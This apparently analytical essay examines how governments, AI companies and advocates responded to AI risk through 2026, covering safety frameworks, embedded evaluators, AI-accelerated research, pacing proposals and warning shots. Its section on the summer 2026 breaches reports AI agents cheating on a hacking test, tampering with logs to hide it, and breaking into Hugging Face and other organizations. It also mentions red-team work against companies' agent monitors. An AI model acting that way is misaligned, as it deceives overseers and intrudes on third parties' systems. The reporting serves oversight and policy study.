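*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their earlier White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The companies averaged only about half of the available points overall, and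 17 percent on protecting their models from theft.

These scores depend heavily on what companies publish, so a careful company that writes little may score below a careless one with good writers. METR's 2026 reviews drew on private information and gave no grades. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated AI research, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

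### Should companies make firm promises at all?

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thinks the AI risk community puts too much effort into demanding commitments. He told Wiblin that the best safety measures change as research advances, so a company shouldn't commit itself to today's. Two or three years earlier, for example, many researchers had wanted to train models on more writing about alignment, so that the models could help with alignment research. Now many would rather remove it, because a model might learn from it to act like a malicious AI, or find out how its developers plan to catch it misbehaving. A company that had promised to include such writing would still be bound to do so, though it now looks like a mistake.

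His example is a good argument against promising to use a particular method. It's less persuasive against promising to publish test results before release, or to let an outsider check them, because both steps are useful whichever method turns out best. A company that can easily revise its policy in response to new science can also revise it when a competitor catches up.

Since companies can make only a few safety changes at a time, Shah also advises outsiders to treat them as apathetic rather than hostile. Researchers who want a company to use an idea should therefore explain exactly what the company has to do and why that won't make anything else worse. His own team now needs people who can get obvious improvements into the product more than it needs people who can think of new ones. He describes company safety teams as "probably the biggest force" in making AI systems technically safe.

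### How much do they spend?

Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on safety. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but gave no number. Leading AI scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, argued in the journal Science in 2024 that companies should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

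The available headcounts suggest a much lower share, but they're old and rough. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 people to 16. OpenAI then employed well over a thousand people, so 16 would be around 1 percent of its staff. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the AI safety field, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety worldwide, while the largest AI companies each employ thousands.

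The percentage of a company's staff who work on safety depends on what counts as safety. Suppose a company has 3,000 technical staff, and 60 of them, or 2 percent, study how to align and control future models. If 240 others work on security and on filters against misuse, the share rises to 10 percent. If 300 more train models to follow instructions, which makes the models both safer and easier to sell, it reaches 20 percent. The company could honestly report any of the three figures. The 2 percent figure is the most relevant to someone worried about losing control of AI, because companies have the weakest commercial reasons to do that work.

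### Keeping Mythos from the public

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because its ability to hack had increased sharply. Instead, through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything comparable. No law required this, and Anthropic gave up the revenue from a general release.

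Some people suspected that the warning was partly advertising. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. The evidence supports Anthropic's main reason for caution, though the limited release may also have been good publicity.

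After a short wait, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had held back an earlier model of the same class because it judged the danger serious enough, but when officials asked it to pause this time, it refused until the government imposed export controls.

Restricting a model's release also doesn't limit its use inside the company. METR had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and that testing before release is therefore not enough.

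### Letting outsiders in

AI companies have worked with outside testers for years, usually on narrow terms. OpenAI says it has supported such tests since GPT-4, and in 2025 it and Anthropic tested each other's models. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could also read the models' raw reasoning, but the companies decided which private information it could make public.

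In September, METR's summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including results on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR wrote the first draft, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it.

That month Amodei promised evaluators the kind of access an employee has. In October six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish details that would help criminals or competitors, so the evaluators would see the evidence on the public's behalf.

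The new terms differ most on publication. Anthropic could veto the whole text of a review of another part of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions. Under the new agreement, Anthropic has no veto but can still require narrow redactions.

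OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. In November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo studies deception by AI systems, Transluce studies how models behave, and Goodfire studies how models work internally.

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with internal tools | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
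| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Apollo can't rely on employees' remarks alone |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
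| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some findings |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of OpenAI's program with the evaluator Apollo. Apollo can publish something an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

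Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By December 4, Apollo's head of research had said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training," according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

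The rule on internal-only models is the most worrying of these limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will examine at least one such model and send their full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but can't tell the public about it. If a company's most dangerous models are the ones it hasn't released, the public will learn the least about them. Transluce can still say which of its requests OpenAI turned down, and it takes no payment beyond computing costs and workspace.

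Outside testers have found problems that AI companies missed. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October METR reported similar results from OpenAI's system. Both companies allowed METR to look for embarrassing faults and announce the results.

### What METR found at Anthropic

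METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, and estimated that the company was advancing about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews and took no money from Anthropic. Scores on Anthropic's internal index of model abilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speedup.

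The result depends on how METR analyzes the data. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Many of the tasks also have clear answers, unlike much real work. Outsiders can't judge the matter for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers speed up.

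METR also compared the findings with what Anthropic had told the public. In August the company wrote that AI was speeding up its progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the company called a factor above 2 plausible, and METR calculated that one of its main indicators implied 1.97, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The measurement was too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording made the acceleration look smaller and the company look more certain than it was.

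The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors in early November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10, in an amended securities filing, it said it had met it, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

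Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each normally supplies half the progress. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

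Finding better methods takes labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, progress on methods rises with the square root of labor, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labor. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much, and perhaps ten by now, because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speedup at about 12 times, but METR had warned in May that such surveys are hard to calibrate.

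Anthropic had disclosed the general trend in September, when Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Anthropic also let METR read the private version, and METR could not have corrected the August wording without it.

### Staff who want to slow down

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These tools would let governments slow the work down later and check that others were doing the same. The employees did not ask for an immediate halt.

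On November 24, Axios reported in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The companies had struggled to contain or control some of these models in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

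Axios didn't say what share of the staff held these views, and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. But the account fits what the companies did. Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models from theft and improve its alignment work. He called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

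### Amodei's proposals

Amodei had called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and hack, so researchers can learn from them, and an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger. This is the usual argument for the safety of a slow takeoff, except that Amodei no longer expected the takeoff to be slow enough by itself.

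He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan had three steps: evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with countries such as China.

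His November essay outlined a law for the leading developers. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic immediately adopted an experimental 14-day wait.

If a company trained such a model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would take up about 12 percent of that time, and a 90-day wait would take up 75 percent. The slowdown would be smaller than these figures, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

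Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, called the essay a step in the right direction but thought it asked for too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is much longer than America's lead over China, so the slowdown would probably need an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and the world would lose the benefits of AI.

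### Why would a company ask for rules?

Optimists can say that institutions responded to danger here, since employees became alarmed, their leaders took them seriously, and one company accepted a delay and proposed a law that would bind itself. Pessimists can answer that companies wouldn't need a law if they could hold back enough on their own. The two waiting periods suggest that both are right. Anthropic has imposed 14 days on itself and wants the law to impose 60 to 90 days on everyone, four to six times as long. Some of the difference may be caution about an untested rule, but much of it is probably because competition keeps a single company from waiting longer.

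The companies can't easily solve this by agreeing among themselves. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competitors who agree to slow down their products can face antitrust challenges, even if they do so for the public good.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios' "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its biggest companies, gets rules that serve its own interests. A safety requirement that costs $50 million a year would take 0.1 percent of a company's revenue if it brings in $50 billion, but 10 percent if it brings in $500 million. A general slowdown could also protect whoever is ahead, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell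 shares when Amodei first proposed one. Anthropic gave critics another reason for suspicion in October, when it circulated a draft bill weaker than one already before Congress.

Other parts of the proposal are harder to explain as self-interest. Amodei wants federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can exceed, whereas a company looking for easy rules would usually prefer one weak national standard. A government that could block risky training would most likely use that power on the company with the strongest models. Karpf is willing to suppose Amodei's concern is genuine, but still objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Whatever the motives, Congress can set the thresholds and waiting periods on the advice of people who don't work for the companies, and exempt developers too small to build a frontier model.

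## What set the response off: capable models, accidents or advocates?

Governments and companies have done much more about AI risk since 2023 than before. But if the AI risk community caused most of this, it is poor evidence of how institutions respond without prompting. A donor who overlooked the community's role could conclude that institutions deal with AI risk on their own, and stop funding the work that made them act.

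The main possible causes of the response are AI models that quickly became more capable, accidents involving AI, and advocates who had asked for action for years. Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Cause | When governments act | Where | What they act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable models | Soon after an impressive release | Wherever people use or fear the models | Whatever the models are visibly good at |
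| Accidents | Soon after the public learns of one | Mostly where it did harm | The kind of harm it did |
| Advocates | When advocates gain money, staff and access | Where advocates live and work | Loss of control, dangerous abilities, testing |

### Did language models start it?

Barnett argued in 2023 that impressive language models had prompted that year's measures. His main evidence was the timing, which fits his claim fairly well.

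| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 14, 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| March 22 | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause |
| March 31 | Italy blocks ChatGPT |
| April 11 | China publishes draft rules for chatbots |
| April 24 | Britain announces £100 million for its AI task force |
| May 30 | Leading AI scientists sign the statement on extinction |
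| October 30 | Biden signs his executive order |

People had warned about losing control of AI long before ChatGPT. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and rich donors were funding work on the problem well before 2022, yet governments did very little. Several of them then acted within five months of ChatGPT's release.

Italy and China are the most useful cases, since the AI risk community had little influence in either. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over OpenAI's handling of personal data and its failure to check users' ages. China's draft rules required chatbots' answers to reflect "core socialist values." In March 2024, after Google's Gemini gave an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, India's government told platforms to get permission before releasing unreliable AI models, then dropped the demand two weeks later. All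 three governments moved quickly without prompting from the AI risk community, but none of these measures dealt with AI systems escaping human control.

In the United States and Britain, it's harder to separate the effect of the models from that of the advocates, because the pause letter came only eight days after GPT-4. The timing of a measure is also weak evidence of who chose its content. GPT-4 may explain why Biden signed his order, one of Barnett's main examples, in 2023, but not why it required developers to report their safety tests. Politico reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a research organization, had helped to write the order. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of the AI risk community, and the order's reporting rule for very large models resembled RAND's recommendations.

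Rules that advocates helped shape can also spread to countries where advocates have little presence, as the testing institutes did. South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024 with safety duties for the largest models, and the government later set the cutoff for those duties at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order.

The possible causes are easier to separate in the events of 2026. After Anthropic announced in April what Mythos could do, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with leading financial executives, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. By May 21 the White House had an executive order ready to sign. NOTUS reported that officials pulled it after David Sacks, the president's former AI czar, raised concerns about its effect on the industry. Trump signed a weaker version on June 2.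 The accident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face can't have caused the order, because OpenAI didn't disclose it until July 21, seven weeks later.

The order's content also fits the explanation that a capable model prompted it. Officials had seen a model that was alarmingly good at hacking, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the order's aims as better cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. The European Commission, which takes a very different view of regulation, reacted to the same model, Mythos, at about the same time. It confirmed a deal with Anthropic for access to the model the day before Trump signed the order, according to PPC Land (2026).

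The AI risk community also had some influence. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of safety concerns, and a company that saw Mythos as an ordinary product might have released it without warning anyone. The order also extended an existing practice. As CSIS notes, five leading developers had already agreed to let the federal testing center examine their models, and people from the AI risk community had helped build that center.

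### What a warning shot needs

A capable model frightens people who understand what it could do, but an accident might persuade everyone else. This is why both optimists and pessimists pay so much attention to warning shots.

Some researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development have listed eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to prompt an effective response. They doubt any single event will meet all eight. The table applies the conditions to one of their cases, a pandemic that somebody starts with a virus designed with AI's help.

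| Condition | What it asks | AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Will the event happen at all? | Plausible, because safeguards against misuse are imperfect |
| Timely | Will people still have time to prevent something worse? | Unclear, because fighting the pandemic could absorb governments while AI kept improving |
| Visceral | Will it make a strong impression? | Yes |
| Sudden | Will people experience it as a single moment? | Yes |
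| Unexpected | Will it surprise people enough to change their minds? | Yes |
| Attributed to AI | Will people believe that AI caused it? | Doubtful, because the virus might carry no sign of how somebody designed it |
| Backlash | Will people turn against further AI development? | Doubtful, because they would want AI's help with vaccines |
| Response available | Is a workable policy ready, with well-placed people behind it? | Depends on what advocates do beforehand |

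Attribution may be the hardest condition to meet here. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and tracing a virus to a chatbot would be even harder. The chatbot's developer could search its records, but it might not have kept the relevant conversations, and it would have a motive to stay quiet. An attacker could also divide the work among several accounts and models.

At least one of several events could meet all eight conditions even if any single event probably would not. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of being met and they were independent, one event would meet all eight only 17 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of five independent events would do so is 60 percent. The conditions are also somewhat correlated, which raises the odds for each event, since a large disaster is more likely to be both visceral and surprising. An event that falls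 short may still make the next one more persuasive.

The backlash condition matters because a shock can also speed people up. In the early 1950s, the National Science Foundation got $3.5 million for its first full year, though the science adviser Vannevar Bush had proposed $33.5 million. The Soviet Union launched the satellite *Sputnik* in October 1957. Within a year Congress passed a law that put large sums into education, and by 1959 the foundation's budget had tripled. Americans already knew about Soviet advances, but *Sputnik* made those advances feel urgent. It led to a race, and an AI event that looked like a Chinese breakthrough could easily do the same.

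### Alarms that come to seem routine

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people will react much even to clear signs of danger. In *Will there be warning shots?* (August 2025), they recall that people used to expect the world to take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems then did both in laboratory tests, and most people paid little attention. There was always an excuse to dismiss the incident, such as an artificial setup or a low rate of misbehavior. They argue that it won't be news when a later system tries a little harder. They call this the "Lemoine effect," after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was conscious. People dismissed the claim, and similar claims have seemed stale ever since.

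They also think that a warning shot would probably come from an AI much weaker than one capable of killing everyone, because a superintelligence with that ability wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first. Companies could then say that the real danger was terrorists, or that a smarter model would have refused to help.

They also argue that a disaster might make AI companies much more willing to fix a problem without making them able to. When a fire killed the crew of *Apollo 1* in 1967, NASA traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. AI developers usually can't trace a model's misbehavior to anything so specific, and instead retrain the model until it misbehaves less often.

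Yudkowsky and Soares don't rule out a strong response to a small AI disaster. They note that the United States responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001, partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Politicians already worried about superintelligence might use a small AI disaster in the same way. This is an argument for preparing beforehand, and it gives advocates a larger role than if accidents produced good policy by themselves.

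### The breaches of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI launched about 10,000 AI agents in a test of their hacking skills. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, gave this account to a Senate subcommittee.

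Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and suspected an AI agent. OpenAI then confirmed that its models were responsible and said they had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal," according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own in 'unprecedented' hack* (2026). A week later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also got into accounts on four other services (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies*, 2026).

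The news prompted Anthropic to search more than 141,000 of its past test runs. On July 30 it announced that its models had broken into three organizations, in some cases as early as April. Two said they hadn't noticed, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). By September 10, CBS News (2026) had published a report of another Anthropic incident, "the fourth of its kind."

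Nobody knew about the April breaches for about three months, so they could not serve as a warning during that time. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, worried that many other incidents may never become public. Hugging Face's alertness and the companies' willingness to disclose therefore mattered a great deal.

The Hugging Face breach met several of the eight conditions. It was sudden, it surprised experts, and OpenAI admitted that its AI was responsible. It was much less visceral than a pandemic, since nobody died or lost electricity and most people have never used Hugging Face.

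| 2026 | What followed | What it deals with |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | Anthropic reports on its past tests | Faulty containment during tests |
| August 3 | The White House finishes its testing framework | Models' ability to hack |
| September 10 | Two senators demand information from OpenAI | What happened, and who knew |
| September 29 | An advocacy group sues OpenAI | Unauthorized access to other people's computers |
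| September 29 | Six companies sign a voluntary accord | Internal controls and audits |
| September 30 | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue AI" | Liability, monitoring and deception |
| By early December | Members of Congress draft the SAFE Act | Tests before a company uses a model internally |

The White House framework wasn't a response to the breaches, because Trump had ordered it in June. It also wouldn't have prevented them, because the agents escaped during this sort of hacking test, before the stronger of the two models involved was released to the public. If governments ask for more hacking tests and companies don't improve containment, agents will have more chances to escape.

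The breaches had two causes. One was a security fault, because the test environment let the agents reach the internet. The other was an alignment fault, because the agents were willing to cheat and hide it. Most of the steps taken in response concern security. The lawsuit, for example, asks a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Even if it succeeds, it would encourage better containment without making the agents more honest. The hearing came closer to addressing alignment. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told senators that models sometimes knowingly deceive people. He asked for independent tests throughout a model's development and for companies to keep models' reasoning readable to humans.

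Hobbhahn had described a scenario in which the public forgets an AI disaster as quickly as an oil spill, which Schubert found implausible. Ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, senators were asking Hobbhahn about an AI incident. "These are our warning shots," he said. Schubert seems to have been closer to right about attention, and the prediction that a stronger escape attempt wouldn't be news has also fared badly.

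It's less clear that the breach alone caused all this activity. Congress did little about it in August. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was resigning from Anthropic, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. Two days later Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, made his own demands. The same week Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until a regulator had set rules. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) reports that lawmakers appeared to be reacting to Coxon as well as to the breach. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley also cited recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry.

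Hawley himself made a more ordinary complaint, that OpenAI was reckless to continue testing after it detected the behavior (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). At the hearing he suggested that a company should have to pay for damage its AI causes, an idea a senator could reach without the AI risk community. Other senators worried that a slowdown would help China, though Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government so strict about the internet would let rogue agents operate freely in its economy.

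By December 5, 137 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had passed no law in response. It's too early to call that a failure, since Congress took about eight months to act after the poisonings of 1937. But Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that an accident involving weak AI mostly leads to measures against weak AI.

### Advocates and their funders

Advocates' role is easiest to see in the drafting and staffing of measures. In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and campaign for it. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 had three sponsors. One was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the extinction statement and received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. The others were Encode Justice, a youth group concerned with AI, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Those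 two groups also sponsored SB 53, the lighter law that Newsom signed.

In June 2023, the British government chose the investor Ian Hogarth to lead its task force, two months after he argued in the Financial Times that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI." The task force's early outside partners included the Center for AI Safety and METR.

In the United States, private donors paid for some of the government's staff. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in federal agencies and congressional offices, including the House science committee and the Senate commerce committee. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Horizon said it didn't direct its fellows' work, but a fellow can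 still influence which experts a busy office calls and which risks it hears about.

The community was just as visible in 2026. Of the five witnesses Liu quotes from the September hearing, three came from METR, Apollo Research and the AI Futures Project. The other two were a law professor and an executive from an industrial cybersecurity firm. The breach gave senators a reason to hold a hearing, but people who had studied loss of control for years explained what the breach meant. Without them, the senators might have treated it as an ordinary hack.

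Advocates' influence has clear limits, though. AI companies ignored the call for a six-month pause, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul cut most of the penalties from New York's law. Advocates also had little influence over the Trump administration in 2026. On September 29 the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Yet the administration had already imposed export controls in June, the strongest federal action so far, because it was worried about hacking.

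Between 2014 and 2022, advocates already had the same arguments and some of the same money, but they did not produce a response. This suggests that they can't do it alone and need an event that makes officials want advice. When that happens, people who already have a draft have a good chance of deciding what the final rule contains.

### What do voters want?

Voters can press politicians to act, whichever of these causes is at work. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52 percent by August 2023. It was 50 percent in 2025, after two more years of rapid progress. That fits the idea that the first impressive chatbots surprised people and later ones seemed routine.

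In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In 2026 CSIS called the same preference overwhelming, and said the public worried about jobs and the effect of data centers on local communities, and doubted AI's benefits.

Fear of catastrophe is common but seems weaker than fear of job loss. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71 percent of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In a YouGov poll that year, 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. The pollsters asked these questions in different ways, so the gap is approximate. People who tell a pollster that they worry about extinction may also never think about it when they vote.

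The evidence from the November 2026 midterms is similar. WilmerHale's "The 2026 Midterms and AI" (November 2026) reported that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills that people blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026) said that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, and judged that strong legislation had become much more likely.

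Those results don't show that voters feared losing control of AI. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so any group that favored Democrats would have done well. Pro-safety groups also had industry funding. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

Anger about jobs and power bills is largely spontaneous, and it could help efforts to reduce AI risk or distract from them. A limit on new data centers would slow AI somewhat, even if its supporters had other goals. A law that made data centers pay for their own power plants would settle the complaint about bills without reducing the danger of losing control of AI.

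### How much would have happened anyway?

The causes worked together, so their shares needn't add up to 100 percent. Suppose a law has a 50 percent chance of passing when there are both alarming models and organized advocates, 15 percent with only the models and 10 percent with only the advocates. Removing the advocates would cut the law's chance by 70 percent, and removing the models would cut it by 80 percent. The unprompted share of the response is the 15 percent chance without advocates divided by the 50 percent chance with both, or 30 percent.

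The next table gives rough guesses at how much of each part of the real response would exist by now if there had been no AI risk community.

| Part of the response | Low | High | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's chatbot rules | 90% | 100% | The government was protecting its control of information |
| Consumer protection cases in the United States | 80% | 95% | Officials used old laws against familiar harms |
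| American tests and controls on hacking | 50% | 85% | Mythos alarmed officials, but Anthropic sounded the alarm |
| European duties on general-purpose models | 30% | 70% | Europe was already writing an AI law, and advocates pressed it to cover these models |
| Government testing institutes | 20% | 60% | Governments wanted expertise, but the community supplied much of it |
| American state laws on frontier models | 10% | 40% | Advocates helped to write them |
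| Company safety frameworks and outside evaluators | 10% | 40% | The community designed the frameworks and founded leading evaluators |

The rows average about 40 to 70 percent. The last four, which contain most of the work on loss of control, average roughly 20 to 50 percent, and that lower range is more relevant to someone who cares mainly about that danger. The overall average also depends on which measures the table includes, and it gives China's chatbot rules the same weight as Europe's duties, which is hard to defend.

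Without the community, some of the missing measures would still have arrived, but later. The United States, for example, might have set up a testing center only after Mythos, about two and a half years later than it did. Other differences are harder to imagine. Fear of dangerous AI helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the models that caused alarm in 2023 and 2026 might have come later, or from companies less willing to talk about their faults.

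Researchers could narrow these ranges by comparing early drafts of laws with advocates' earlier proposals and asking officials what they had planned before anyone contacted them. They could also check whether congressional offices that got a Horizon fellow wrote more bills about loss of control than offices that applied and narrowly missed out. Mythos, the disclosure of the breaches and Coxon's resignation were weeks or months apart in 2026, so counting how often legislators mentioned loss of control after each one would show which had the most effect. The same count in countries with few advocates would be especially useful if researchers excluded rules copied from Washington, London or Brussels.

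## Have forecasters underestimated how much society would respond?

Sleepwalk bias is a forecasting error, so the most direct way to look for it is to compare predictions about AI with what happened. People who wrote long stories about the future of AI have mostly expected too little reaction. People who bet on whether Congress would pass a particular law by a given date seem, if anything, to have expected too much. Few of these predictions can be checked yet, and some are vague enough that people could disagree about whether they came true.

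| Date | Prediction | By December 5, 2026 | Error so far |
|---|---|---|---|
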